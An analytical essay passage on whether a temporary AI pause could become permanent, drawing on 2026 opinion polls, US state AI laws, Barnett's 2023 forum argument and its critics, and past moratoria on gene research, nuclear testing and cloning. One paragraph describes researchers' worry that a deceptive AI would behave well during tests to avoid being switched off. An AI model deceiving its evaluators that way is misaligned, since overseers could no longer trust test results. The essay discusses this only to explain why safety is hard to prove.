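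Earlier polls had found similar results. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) found 63% holding this view in February, and YouGov (2026) found 71% in early May. People who think AI is advancing too fast may want it to slow down without wanting it to stop.

| Poll | When | Answers on the pace of AI |
|---|---|---|
| Pew Research Center | 17–23 February 2026 | Too quickly 63%, about right 19%, too slowly 2%, not sure 16% |
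| YouGov | 9–11 May 2026 | Too fast 71%, too slowly 2% |
| Labow, for AP-NORC | 24–28 September 2026 | Too fast 64%, about right 27%, too slowly 8% |
| Quinnipiac University Poll | Published 30 September 2026 | Stop until safety can be evaluated 30%, slow down 47% |

The AP-NORC and Pew polls did not offer a permanent ban as an answer, so they don't measure support for one. Quinnipiac gave people four options for what American AI companies should do, and 30% chose to "stop developing powerful AI systems until their safety can be evaluated". That answer allows development to resume, so both people who wanted AI never to be built and people who wanted a six-month review might have picked it. The Future of Life Institute did include "never" in a poll it published alongside the Statement on Superintelligence in October 2025, but its headline figure of 64% combined the people who chose "never"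 with those who wanted to wait until superintelligence was proven safe. The most direct evidence is from CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), which reported in September that Americans want to slow AI development "but not stop it".

Fear of extinction does not necessarily mean support for a ban. In the September Quinnipiac poll, 73% of adults were concerned that future AI "could potentially threaten human survival", 38% of them very concerned and 35% somewhat. The question was about a possibility, so someone who put the risk at 2% could reasonably be somewhat concerned, and Bostrom himself would have to say he was concerned.

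Of the same people, 86% supported making AI companies meet independent safety standards even if this slowed them down, and 9% opposed it. Such regulation would let development continue. It is close to the conditional licensing that Bostrom considers better in theory than an outright ban, though he doubts that anyone could specify the criteria precisely enough.

### Whether praising AI has become costly

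In the worst weeks of September, people were still defending AI in public and being rude about its critics. *Some of All Fears* (Sharp, 2026), an essay in a technology newsletter, called that month's conversation "absurd and irresponsible" and suggested treating AI insiders as "fringe activists who are sometimes right but often wrong". *We have nothing to fear but AI fear itself* (Albergotti, 2026), published in the news outlet Semafor, argued that blind belief in warnings of extinction distracts from economic and social risks. Jordan told Cerf that science-fiction fears were "very, very harmful" to technological development once they dominated debate. Jordan and Bostrom both worry about the effects of alarm, but for opposite reasons. Jordan thinks superintelligence is a science-fiction idea, while Bostrom thinks it is the way to humanity's best futures.

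None of the three seems to have suffered much for it. It helps defenders that President Trump has argued against slowing down, on the grounds that China would gain an advantage. In the AP-NORC poll, about half of adults also thought it highly important for the government to promote technological innovation.

If a stigma is forming around AI, it has attached more to the people who sell it than to those who use or praise it. Quinnipiac found that 74% of Americans had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, and 45% had none at all. Distrust of an industry can lead to harsh laws, but people outside the industry are still free to argue for repealing them.

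Meanwhile, people have been using AI more. In NORC's surveys of American adults, the share who never used AI in their personal lives fell from 51% in April 2025 to 38% that November, while the share who used it daily rose from 14% to 21% (*AI Adoption Report*, 2026). At work, never-users fell from 58% to 45%. *Americans and AI 2026*, a Pew report (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026), found that more Americans were using chatbots, yet views tilted negative, even among younger adults. People also complain about social media and believe it harms society, but keep using it, so it is hard to tell from their disapproval what they would give up.

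### Whether politicians are competing to oppose it

A politician who wants to run against AI has an obvious opening. In Labow's figures, 23% of adults trusted the Democrats more on AI, 21% trusted the Republicans more and 39% trusted neither. Only 31% approved of Trump's handling of AI. Ortutay and Sanders report that data centres have become prominent in major races before the midterm elections.

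Some politicians have moved toward regulating AI. In Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* (2026), Senator Chris Van Hollen, a Democrat, calls to "pump the brakes until we have rules in place", including mandatory safeguards and testing. The slowdown he wants would end once those rules existed. Trump has moved less far. According to the critical account in Dispatches' *AI and Its Discontents*, Congress refused to bar states from regulating AI for a decade, Trump tried to impose the bar by executive order in December 2025, and by March 2026 he was accepting some regulation, with the midterms in view.

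But the gap between the parties is widening. In YouGov's poll of late May 2026, 71% of Democrats and 66% of Republicans thought AI was advancing too quickly. In the AP-NORC poll four months later, the figures were 76% and 54%. The comparison is rough because the pollsters were different, but it fits YouGov's finding that fear of extinction has grown only among liberals. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) found in September that 53% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans called the risks very serious.

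Polarisation makes a bad law more likely but a permanent one less likely. Bostrom lists it among the ways a campaign for a pause could backfire, because hostile camps cannot pass careful rules or adjust them later, and because AI companies might unite and play down the risks. But if one party passed a ban, the other would try to repeal it. The last step of the stigma route requires a taboo that both parties respect, and in the United States the parties are moving further apart.

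### Data centres and bills to halt construction

The measures that most resemble a ban have targeted data centres. In August 2025 the city of St. Charles, Missouri, stopped new data centres for a year. A New York bill of February 2026 would halt permits for at least three years. In April 2026 Maine's legislature passed a moratorium on large data centres until November 2027, but the governor vetoed it. In Congress, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez proposed in March 2026 halting construction of new AI data centres until the country had national safeguards.

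The first three end, or would have ended, on set dates. The Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez bill is closer to what Bostrom fears, because its restrictions would end only after Congress passed other laws, and Congress could fail to agree on those for years. Even a long local moratorium does little to stop superintelligence, since a company can build in another county or country.

Local opposition also seems to depend partly on cost. In the Politico poll, 37% of people would support a new data centre in their area and 28% would oppose it. Support fell to 23% if it added $5 a month to their energy bills and to 12% if it added $50. People who change their minds over $5 are objecting to the cost, which is very different from thinking that data centres should not exist, and a company could win many of them back by paying. Protesters who marched past the London offices of OpenAI, Meta and Google DeepMind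 in 2026 made a broader demand, but they too asked for a pause until legislation was in place.

### What the laws require

Legislatures have so far passed laws that allow frontier AI development to continue. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report incidents within 15 days, and it protects whistleblowers. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and applies to frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. The trade publication The Paypers reported in November 2026 that these developers will have to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation. Illinois's SB 315, signed in July 2026, is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028, according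 to the law firm Morrison Foerster.

None of the three laws stops a company from training a more powerful model. They could indirectly help stigma lead to a ban, because they create offices, reporting duties and a record of incidents that a later, angrier legislature could use. They could just as easily reduce public anger, since voters who want independent safety standards, as 86% do, have less reason to ask for a ban once they get them. The evidence does not yet favour either guess, because two of the laws have not taken effect.

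More than a billion people now use AI, and a politician who tried to take it away would meet resistance even from many who tell pollsters they dislike it. This is strong evidence against a ban on AI in general, which is what a stigma on the whole subject would produce, but much weaker evidence against a ban on superintelligence. A law could forbid training models stronger than today's while leaving every existing chatbot running, so users would lose nothing they already had. They would miss out on the cures and other benefits that Bostrom expects from more advanced systems, but people rarely organise to defend what they have never had. AI companies would fight such a law, but three-quarters of Americans do not trust them.

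## How a temporary pause could become permanent

Governments that never wanted a permanent ban might also end up with one if they paused AI for a good reason, intending to resume, and then kept putting off the restart. The fullest case that this could happen is Matthew Barnett's *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause*, posted on 19 September 2023 during the Effective Altruism Forum's *AI pause debate 2023*. Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger, reviewed the debate in *Pause For Thought* (2023). He wrote that everyone in it thought AI was dangerous, but that they disagreed about what a pause meant, whether it was possible and whether it would help.

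### Barnett's estimate

Barnett estimated a 10% to 50% chance that society will impose a legal restriction that delays advanced AI by more than ten years compared with leaving developers alone, and that has no fixed or predictable end. He defined advanced AI as AGI that costs less than $25 an hour to run.

Barnett's range of 10% to 50% includes halts that eventually end. A restriction that governments lifted after 12 years would count, as long as nobody could have predicted the date. He gave no figure for a halt that never ends, which he thought much less plausible. To get one from his range, a reader would have to multiply it by the chance that a long halt lasts forever. If that chance were one in twenty, the result would be 0.5% to 2.5%. If it were one in five, the result would be 2% to 10%, close to Zvi Mowshowitz's guess that humanity has a 1% to 10% chance of never building AGI.

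Barnett based the range mainly on a trend, not a calculation. Before 2022, hardly anyone who worried about AI risk demanded immediate strict regulation, but by 2023 such demands were common. He expected them to become more frequent and stronger as AI improved. The demands have grown since, but the laws have not gone as far as the demands.

One commenter on the essay thought the true figure was under 1%, and probably "a flat zero". He listed ten powers that could build advanced AI even under sanctions and supposed that each had a 20% chance of pausing. The chance that all ten would pause is then 0.2^10, or about one in ten million. Another reader objected that the ten decisions are not independent, because every government sees the same evidence about whether AI is dangerous. If the others always followed the first, the chance would be 20%. The first commenter's better point was that the more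 countries pause, the more a single country gains by carrying on.

In 2025 Barnett co-founded Mechanize, a company that aims to automate all human work, with Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, whose research he had cited in the essay. He now has a financial interest in AI not being paused. But he published the argument before co-founding the company, and readers can check its steps themselves.

### Three routes to a halt with no end

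Barnett expected such a halt to happen in roughly one of three ways. Governments could write an indefinite pause into law, out of a broad fear like the one people have of human cloning. They could declare a short pause and then extend it, as Germany did with its three-month nuclear moratorium in 2011. Or they could permit AI in principle but regulate it so strictly that nobody builds it. Barnett blames regulation of this kind for part of the long stagnation of American nuclear power.

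The routes differ in what happens if politicians do nothing. An indefinite law stays in force until a legislature repeals it, while a pause with an end date expires unless somebody renews it. Under strict licensing, officials decide, and they can keep a project waiting for years without refusing it, so no politician has to vote for a ban. Bostrom makes a similar distinction in his list of ways a pause could go wrong. A pause "initially sold as a brief moratorium" could become what he calls a de facto permaban, or governments could keep extending it without ever making it permanent.

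Of the three, the extended pause most needs explaining, because somebody has to choose to extend it, perhaps many times. Barnett nevertheless thought that governments would extend a temporary moratorium "by default", because nobody could show that lifting it was safe, lifting it would look dangerous, and many people would want the ban for reasons unrelated to safety.

### A demand for proof that nobody can meet

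A law might let companies resume work once they have proved that their systems are safe, but Barnett knew of no method that could strictly prove this. Many researchers worry most about an AI that hides its intentions. Such a system would behave well during tests because its makers would otherwise switch it off, so good behaviour is weak evidence of safety. If a safe system passes a test 99% of the time and a deceptive one passes 95% of the time, a pass lowers a regulator's estimate of the chance that a system is deceptive from 20% to only about 19%.

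Barnett thought only an "incredible breakthrough" in interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a model, would change this. Without one, he did not expect companies to meet the standard in six months and doubted they could in decades, or "perhaps even centuries".

A law could require less than proof, though. Governments license drugs and aircraft on evidence that leaves some risk, and they could do the same with AI. One reader of the essay thought a pause of several decades would be worthwhile even if it gave humanity only a 20% chance of becoming 80% sure that AI was safe. But even under a looser standard, people might disagree about when to end the pause. Barnett, replying to another reader, asked how anyone would decide that researchers had done enough, and guessed that at every point a significant fraction of people would say they had not. He did not expect complete agreement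 until perhaps long after companies had deployed the technology.

Experts will probably never agree completely that advanced AI is safe, but governments permit many things without complete agreement. If the law requires agreement before development can resume, however, the most cautious people can prevent the restart. Max Tegmark's two conditions, a scientific consensus and strong public support, are open to this objection. A rule that stated what evidence was needed and let an agency decide whether it had been provided would be less open to it, although Nick Bostrom doubts that anyone could state the evidence precisely enough.

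David Manheim, a policy researcher who supports a moratorium, answered the objection in the comments by saying that some of the restrictions should be permanent. He wanted permanent oversight of every system that was not "pretty rigorously provably safe", while experts cleared particular kinds of AI that they had come to understand, much as a ban on nuclear tests leaves laboratories free to study nuclear power. Barnett replied that he would accept good permanent rules if anyone knew how to write them, but that a moratorium normally means nobody builds the technology until it ends. Their disagreement was partly about what "moratorium" means. But if Barnett is right that nobody can meet a standard of proof, Manheim's permanent rules would keep advanced AI from ever being built.

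### A restart that looks more dangerous every year

Alexander explains that AI improves because researchers find better methods and chips get faster and cheaper. A short pause in training large models might slightly slow the development of better methods, but it would not slow the chips. When the pause ended, companies could use all the new hardware at once, and AI would improve in one jump instead of gradually. This problem is called compute overhang. Alexander thinks gradual progress is safer, because researchers can find and fix faults in fairly simple systems before they face powerful ones.

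Barnett wrote that the price of computation has halved roughly every two to three years since 1945. If it halves every two and a half years, developers could buy about 15% more computation for the same money after a six-month pause, and 16 times as much after a ten-year pause. Better methods would add to this. Erdil and Besiroglu estimated, with wide uncertainty, that the computation needed for a given performance in computer vision halved about every nine months. Ten years at that rate would bring a further gain of about 10,000-fold, although research would surely slow if nobody could train large models.

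Barnett thought governments might hesitate to end a long pause because everyone could see the jump coming. Each year of hesitation would make the jump larger and the next year's decision harder. He thought governments might "repeatedly double down" or lift the pause so slowly that the effect would be much the same.

A pause could be lifted gradually over years rather than generations. If regulators doubled the permitted size of training runs every six months, developers would absorb a 16-fold overhang in two years. The overhang builds up only if chips keep improving, and one commenter doubted they would if a ban made hardware ten times as expensive, since profit drives the improvement.

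Nora Belrose, an AI researcher who opposes a pause, feared nearly the opposite of Barnett's outcome. In *AI pause will likely backfire* (2023), Belrose argued that countries outside the pause would catch up, and that political pressure would then force a sudden restart, with no time to ease the limits gradually. Overhang could therefore prolong a pause or make it end badly, depending mostly on whether anyone outside the pause is still working on AI.

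### People who want the ban for other reasons

The people who ask for a pause do not control it afterwards. Barnett warned that others could take it over to protect jobs, for moral reasons or because they liked things as they were. In the comments he added environmentalists who fear the effects of uncontrolled growth and cultural conservatives who fear for traditional values. He thought most popular ideologies contained similar reasons for fear.

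The commenter who put the chance at zero replied that such groups have little money. Investors were putting about $100 billion a year into AI in 2023, and 1% of that would buy a lot of lobbying. He thought a ban might be an issue, like animal rights, that neither main American party supports. Since then the issue has become more prominent, but the industry has also grown far richer.

In *How Could A Moratorium Fail?*, which Alexander quotes, Manheim was "mostly convinced" by the debate that restrictions could delay advanced AI by a decade. But he was "very much not convinced" that a policy would stay in place indefinitely once people agreed it was irrelevant. Barnett's point about other motives matters here, because someone who supports a ban to save jobs would never agree that it had become irrelevant. Still, those supporters would have to keep winning votes against everyone who wanted cures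 and wealth, who by then would include the original advocates of the pause.

### How "not today" can win every time

In 2026, Bostrom added another possibility in a footnote to the paper on optimal timing. Even if everyone involved wants superintelligence eventually, they could say "not today" when the launch date arrives and again at every later date. This could happen because people often give much less weight to something slightly delayed than to something immediate, but hardly distinguish between two distant dates, a pattern economists call hyperbolic discounting. Bostrom's example is someone who has resolved to swim but hesitates at the edge of the cold water. A constant discount rate would explain this only if the swimmer discounted the future by about 50% a minute, which would be absurd for their other decisions.

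Suppose, for example, that the danger people face on the day superintelligence is launched counts as −10, and the benefit a year later counts as +16. Suppose also that people multiply the value of anything t years away by 1/(1 + t), so that it counts for half at one year and a third at two. A launch t years from now is then worth −10/(1 + t) + 16/(2 + t).

| Launch date | Cost as felt now | Benefit as felt now | Total |
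|---|---|---|---|
| Today | −10.00 | 8.00 | −2.00 |
| In 1 year | −5.00 | 5.33 | 0.33 |
| In 2 years | −3.33 | 4.00 | 0.67 |
| In 3 years | −2.50 | 3.20 | 0.70 |
| In 4 years | −2.00 | 2.67 | 0.67 |
| In 10 years | −0.91 | 1.33 | 0.42 |

The best plan is to launch in three years, so people sincerely adopt it. But three years later, launching immediately is worth −2, and the best plan is again to launch in three years. They never build superintelligence, even though they never decide against it. People who discounted at a steady 3% a year would value a launch today at about 5.5 and a launch next year at about 5.4, so they would launch immediately. With a steady rate, people's preference between two launch dates does not reverse as the dates get closer.

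The trap depends on steep discounting and on the danger coming before the benefit. In this example, people would launch immediately if something a year away counted for more than about 77% of its present weight. The order of danger and benefit may also be different for the people who decide. An AI company might see the profit and glory at once and the harm later. If the gain is 10 now and the harm is 16 a year later, a launch today is worth +2 under the same discounting, so the company goes ahead with something it should never do. Hyperbolic discounting is therefore as good an explanation of recklessness as of endless delay.

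Bostrom noticed that the delay could continue even if the reasoning behind it never changed. Suppose launching the AI carries a 20% risk of killing everyone, each year of safety research lowers this by half a percentage point, and the people in charge are healthy 45-year-olds with a 0.2% chance of dying in any year. Waiting a year improves their chance of reaching the new era, since it lowers the launch risk by 0.5 points and adds only a 0.2-point risk of dying first. It lowers the average person's chance, because roughly 0.76% of the world's population dies each year. Twenty years later those people are 65, their yearly risk of dying is above 1%, and they would now like to launch. But they have retired, and a new group of 45-year-olds makes the same calculation and decides to wait.

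In this example the delay lasts 40 years, until the risk reaches zero, and about 2.5 billion people die in the meantime at today's rate. The delay would last forever only if something kept renewing the danger, such as better hardware making the unlaunched system more powerful every year. Bostrom's assumption that those with influence are "neither very old nor very sick" is also doubtful, since in late 2026 Donald Trump is 80 and Xi Jinping is 73. An 80-year-old American man has about a 6% chance of dying within a year. If leaders thought only of their own survival, these two would have more reason than most people to hurry the launch.

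### Why competition would usually end it

Bostrom thought that in the world as it is, competition among several developers "would probably prevent" endless postponement, since the least patient of them can launch without waiting for the rest. If each developer had a 10% chance of losing patience every year, a single developer would have a 35% chance of still waiting after ten years. With five developers, the chance that all of them were still waiting would be about 0.5%.

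Bostrom worries more about one dominant developer, or one international body with broad discretion, controlling the timing, so he ranks pauses by who imposes them. If the leading company pauses alone, the pause ends when a competitor catches up, which he says would take a few months. A government moratorium can last longer. A strictly enforced international prohibition carries the greatest risk of becoming permanent, because nobody in any country could continue the work.

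Competition can also end a pause too soon. Zach Stein-Perlman, an AI policy researcher who took part in the 2023 debate, told Alexander that the United States might pause, notice China catching up and resume development early. Companies would then use their accumulated hardware at the worst moment. To prevent this, advocates of a pause want agreements that bind all the main rivals. One guest on Wiblin's podcast calls for a moratorium on superintelligence and a US–China deal that each side can verify. Such a deal would make a pause safer and more effective, but it would also remove the competition that Bostrom expects to end a pause that has gone on too long.

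### Whether a lasting pause needs a police state

If some country will always try to break a pause, the pause can become permanent only if someone enforces it everywhere. Barnett argued that enforcing it for several decades would probably take a world government with intrusive surveillance. He compared the problem to tax havens, which persist even though governments broadly agree that they want to get rid of them, because each haven gains by defecting. A country that broke an AI ban would gain far more, and might become richer than the rest of the world combined within a decade.

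The cost of cheating would also fall. Barnett used the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith's estimate that the human brain performs around 10¹⁵ operations a second. Over a billion seconds, about the first 30 years of a life, that is 10²⁴ operations, which cost about $1 million in 2023. If developers ever matched the brain's efficiency, they could train a human-level AI for that price. With prices halving every two and a half years, the cost would fall to about $62,000 after ten years, $4,000 after twenty and $250 after thirty.

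A ban that made chips 11 times as expensive would delay advanced AI by only about a decade if hardware kept improving. Preventing better methods would be even harder, because they come from small experiments and published papers, and police would have to suppress what most people regard as free speech. One commenter pointed out that the argument depends on AI being able to learn as efficiently as people do. Barnett replied that this only had to become possible eventually. He thought the human genome was too small for evolution to have given the brain a head start that AI could not match.

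To show what enforcement might involve, Barnett quoted Bostrom's earlier work on containing cheap and catastrophic technologies. In one passage, everybody wears a "freedom tag" around the neck, with cameras and microphones that constantly send data to computers, and officers step in when the software detects something suspicious. Barnett argued that an indefinite pause would fail in the long run without something like this, though he did not accuse advocates of a pause of wanting it.

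Barnett suggested that if a regime of that kind were stable, people might come to see a world without technical progress as natural and desirable after a few centuries, and nobody would be left who wanted to lift the ban. He also thought a totalitarian culture might survive after AI development resumed, just as East Germans still vote differently from West Germans decades after reunification. Belrose went further in *AI pause will likely backfire*, arguing that enforcement would raise the risk of permanent global tyranny, which would be an existential catastrophe even if someone later built AI.

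In the comments, Stein-Perlman accepted for the sake of argument that an indefinite pause would require totalitarianism, but denied that this made totalitarianism much more likely. He thought people and states would "almost certainly prefer not-pausing to totalitarianism". He found it hard to imagine Western countries agreeing to the surveillance Bostrom described, and thought a pause could do most of its good without being indefinite. Barnett was baffled that anyone could call totalitarianism extremely unlikely when about 26% of the world's people already live in closed autocracies. He also argued that campaigning for an indefinite pause was pointless if such a pause was impossible, and that if it was possible, its consequences would be terrible.

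But Stein-Perlman's reply weakens the warning about a permanent ban. If, as Barnett claims, only a police state could keep a ban going, and governments would lift the ban before they accepted a police state, then the ban would not be permanent. To answer this, Barnett would have to argue that a world police state is a realistic prospect. Existing autocracies are poor evidence for that, because they govern single countries and compete with each other.

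Others thought a ban could last without a police state, which better supports the fear of permanence. One reader of Barnett's essay said that if AI had barely changed between 2030 and 2230, their first guess would be that strong norms, treaties and monitoring of specialised hardware had held it back. Greg Colbourn, who favours an indefinite pause, expected a taboo like the one on human cloning, and thought governments would at first need to ban only very large concentrations of chips. Barnett agreed that a very long taboo was possible but thought it improbable. Cloning one person might cost tens of millions of dollars, whereas someone who had trained an AGI once could copy it for almost nothing. People also buy the same kinds of chips to play video games, and few feel the disgust towards chatbots that they feel towards cloning.

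Alexander thought it "silly to worry about world dictatorships" because treaties usually fail when countries don't sign them or when they don't work. He expected people who dislike AI enough to support a ban to stop supporting it once it affected their laptops. When he entered drastic limits on computing power into a forecasting tool in 2023, the predicted arrival of transformative AI moved only from 2040 to 2070. But he had some doubt, because California has almost stopped building houses without becoming a police state. He wrote that someone proposing this a century ago would have been told it was impossible.

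In an email to Alexander, Barnett replied that people in the 1920s did foresee where zoning would lead. The Supreme Court upheld zoning in 1926 against plaintiffs who feared this kind of outcome. Barnett also pointed out that a housing ban can work with exceptions but an AI ban cannot, since banning AI in the United States is no use if somebody can train it in Switzerland. Alexander reasoned that annoying rules alone could not hold AI back for decades, but he conceded "maybe" because governments have a record of banning things by making them tiresome. He thought it more likely that progress would become so slow that AI never arrived than that a global police state would emerge.

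Several of these disagreements stem from different views of how dangerous AI is. Barnett accepted that a police state would be better than a clearly imminent AI catastrophe, but he thought the evidence for such a catastrophe was too abstract, and he expected most advanced AI to be more ethical than most people. Colbourn expected extinction by default and wrote of the police state, "If that's what it takes, then so be it."

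Without relying on either forecast, Manheim replied that nobody knows how much time safety research will need, and that it would be "foolhardy" to go without a stop button merely because the extra time might turn out to be unnecessary. He argued that the institutions that could halt AI development take years to set up, so governments that wait until the danger is obvious will start too late. Barnett said he would prefer to discuss how much developers should spend on safety compared with capabilities. Manheim agreed that this mattered, but said it was a reason to have the button in case the spending proved too low. However, a working button would have to stop every serious developer in the world, and whoever controlled it would have sole say over timing, which Bostrom thinks could lead to endless delay.

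## What earlier bans and moratoria show

Barnett based his forecast partly on past moratoria. In *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause*, he wrote that moratoria on technologies seem to be either quickly lifted or later turned into indefinite bans. He put the 1974 moratorium on recombinant DNA and the 2014 American pause on gain-of-function research in the first group, and above-ground nuclear tests, human cloning and the editing of heritable genes in the second. The cases fit these groups less well than he suggested. The American government has since brought back the pause on gain-of-function research, this time without an end date. The nuclear moratorium, which he described as turning into a treaty, collapsed two years before the treaty was signed.

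### Two halts in biology that ended

Recombinant DNA is genetic material that scientists make by joining pieces from different organisms. By 1973 researchers had used it to make the gut bacterium *E. coli* resistant to an antibiotic, and some worried that altered bacteria might spread resistance, toxins or cancer genes. *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1974), a letter in the journal *Science*, asked scientists around the world to put off two types of experiment until researchers had evaluated the hazards better or found adequate ways to stop the molecules spreading. One type gave bacteria new toxins or resistance to antibiotics, and the other joined the DNA of animal viruses to DNA that copies itself in bacteria. The letter also called for an international meeting early the next year.

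Every laboratory complied, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*. In February 1975, seven months after the letter, about 150 scientists met at Asilomar in California, and most concluded that the work should resume under strict guidelines. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), which paid for most of the research, issued guidelines in July 1976. For each type of experiment, they specified a level of physical containment, from ordinary laboratory practice up to airlocks and protective clothing, and the use of weakened bacteria. For one level of risk, only one bacterium in 100 million was expected to survive outside the laboratory. Within a few years, experience showed that the dangers were minimal. Legislators proposed legal controls, but none became law.

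Recombinant DNA research could resume with good containment, without proof that it was safe, and the experiments then provided evidence of its safety. The people who called for the pause also wanted it to end. Herbert Boyer, who signed the letter calling for the halt, co-founded Genentech in 1976 to make medicines with the technique.

Gain-of-function research makes a pathogen more dangerous in the laboratory so that scientists can learn which natural strains to fear. In October 2014, after accidents with anthrax and bird flu at government laboratories, the U.S. Government (2014) stopped new funding for experiments likely to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful or more contagious in mammals. It promised to end the pause once it had adopted a new policy. It expected this to take nine months, but it took three years and two months. NIH's *Notice Announcing the Removal of the Funding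 Pause for Gain-of-Function Research Projects* (2017) ended the pause in December 2017 and replaced it with a government review of each risky project.

Officials could make exceptions, which limited the harm from the long overrun. Scientific American's *U.S. Lifts Moratorium on Funding Controversial, High-Risk Virus Research* reported that the pause had stopped 21 projects and ten of them later got funding through exemptions. Some scientists wanted the halt to continue. The Harvard epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch argued that the government should extend it to privately funded work.

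### A suspension that became a ban

In May 2025 President Trump suspended federal funding again. The suspension, ordered in the White House's *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research* (2025), covered "dangerous gain-of-function research" and was to last "at least until" officials had written a new policy, which they were given 120 days to do. The order came one day before a stricter oversight policy from 2024 was due to take effect, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety*. By September the deadline had passed with no new policy, the magazine Reason (2025) reported. The administration released one on 28 July 2026, almost 15 months after the order, according to NIH's *Release of U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026).

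The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) turned the suspension into a ban. It prohibits federal funding of this research and states that nobody should do such work "domestically or abroad in any circumstance". Officials must review the policy at least every four years, but it has no end date. The ban covers any organism that causes disease in people, animals or plants, whereas the 2014 pause covered three kinds of virus. Projects with only a possibility of producing a more dangerous organism can still receive federal funding if an independent panel finds that they fall outside the ban. Privately funded research can also continue for now, because the government needs new legislation to stop it.

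This is the closest recent match to the outcome Barnett fears, in which a halt meant to last until experts wrote the rules ends with rules that forbid the work. But between the 2014 pause and the 2026 ban, the government funded such research case by case for more than seven years. The ban also followed a pandemic that many Americans blame on a laboratory, and it came under a president who accused the previous administration of "recklessness" over this research.

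The two halts also fit Bostrom's claim that a halt run by experts is more likely to end than one driven by a political movement. Officials and scientific advisers ran the 2014 pause, which ended, while the 2025 suspension began as a president's response to public anger and became a ban. But this is only one pair of cases, and the evidence about the danger had changed between them. The cases do show that an agency able to lift a halt can also bring it back, even if the halt ended on good terms.

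### Nuclear tests

Declassified American papers collected in *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963* (Burr and Montford, 2003) show that President Eisenhower offered in August 1958 to stop all nuclear tests, including underground ones, for one year if the Soviet Union and Britain did the same. The three governments would use the time to negotiate a permanent ban. This differs from Barnett's description of the 1958 moratorium as a halt to above-ground tests that the Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963 later wrote into law.

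When the year was nearly up, the talks had stalled. Time reported that Eisenhower extended the halt by two months, over the objections of the Defense Department and the Atomic Energy Commission. Britain did the same, and the Soviet Union announced that it would not test until another country did. After that, no government wanted the blame for going first, much as Barnett expects with AI. According to the JFK Library's *Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*, the moratorium lasted from November 1958 to September 1961, nearly three times as long as planned. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, broke it during the crisis over Berlin. The two superpowers tested more than 200 weapons in 1961 and 1962, whereas they and Britain had carried out 231 atmospheric tests in the six years from 1953 to 1958. People who worry about compute overhang expect a similar jump at the end of an AI pause.

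Negotiators reached the 1963 nuclear test ban treaty by giving up on a complete ban. They could not agree on how many inspections each country should allow to check whether a tremor was an earthquake or a bomb. The Soviets had offered two or three a year, while the Americans wanted eight to ten, though Kennedy would consider five or six. The treaty therefore banned tests in the atmosphere, under water and in space, but still allowed them underground. The American military accepted this because it could go on developing weapons, and underground tests became routine. France and China refused to sign and tested in the atmosphere for years.

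The halt to American nuclear testing that began in 1992 is better evidence for Barnett's argument than the earlier halt he chose. That year Congress passed the Hatfield–Exon–Mitchell amendment, which stopped tests for nine months. President Clinton then extended the halt, and the United States has not set off a nuclear explosion for 34 years. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Nuclear Weapons Tests* (2025) calls this a voluntary moratorium and notes that the country has kept its Nevada site ready to resume testing. Since 1993 American scientists have checked the weapons by other means, under a programme called stockpile stewardship.

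The moratorium on nuclear testing has held without a world government or even a treaty in force. Kommersant's *Договор, не испытанный временем* (2026) reports that 179 countries have ratified the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996, but that it has still not taken effect. India and Pakistan tested in 1998, and North Korea tested several times between 2006 and 2017, but the largest nuclear powers did not follow them.

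One country could quickly end the halt in nuclear testing, even though it has lasted a generation. Arms Control Association's *Trump Says U.S. Will Resume Nuclear Testing* (2025) reports that the president announced on 30 October 2025 that testing would resume, and that the energy secretary said three days later that no nuclear explosions were planned. President Putin then told the Russian military to prepare options for testing, according to the Deep Cuts Commission, a group of American, Russian and German arms control experts. Putin's spokesman said Russia would keep to the moratorium unless the United States tested.

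### Cloning and gene-edited babies

Barnett thinks that governments may never lift their moratoria on human cloning and on editing genes that children inherit, unless the bans become impossible to enforce. Some of these bans began as temporary measures. California banned human cloning for five years in 1997 and made the ban permanent in 2002. Since late 2015, Congress has included a clause in its annual spending laws that stops the Food and Drug Administration from considering trials that would start a pregnancy with a gene-edited embryo. The clause expires every year unless Congress repeats it, which it has kept doing. An end date does little to stop a ban from becoming permanent when legislators can easily renew it and dropping it would start a fight about designer babies.

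These bans take little away from most people. Few want a clone, and parents who carry a genetic disease can usually avoid passing it on by screening embryos. Breaking the taboo can also ruin a career. When the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of gene-edited twins in 2018, other scientists condemned him, and a Chinese court later sentenced him to three years in prison.

### Nuclear power in Germany and the United States

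Germany's nuclear moratorium is the closest example of how a temporary AI pause could become permanent. In March 2011, days after the Fukushima accident, Chancellor Angela Merkel shut down the seven oldest of the country's 17 reactors for three months of safety checks. None of the seven ever restarted. That summer parliament voted to close the rest by the end of 2022, and the last three shut in April 2023.

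But Germany had decided to abandon nuclear power long before Fukushima. In 2002 an earlier government had passed a law to phase it out, and Merkel's coalition had postponed the closures a few months before the accident. The moratorium returned the country to a plan that many voters already supported. *Incentivized technologies not pursued*, a list by the research group AI Impacts, attributes such decisions to local opposition that grew into a national movement, helped by accidents. A three-month AI pause would be most likely to become permanent in a country that already had a large, organised movement against AI.

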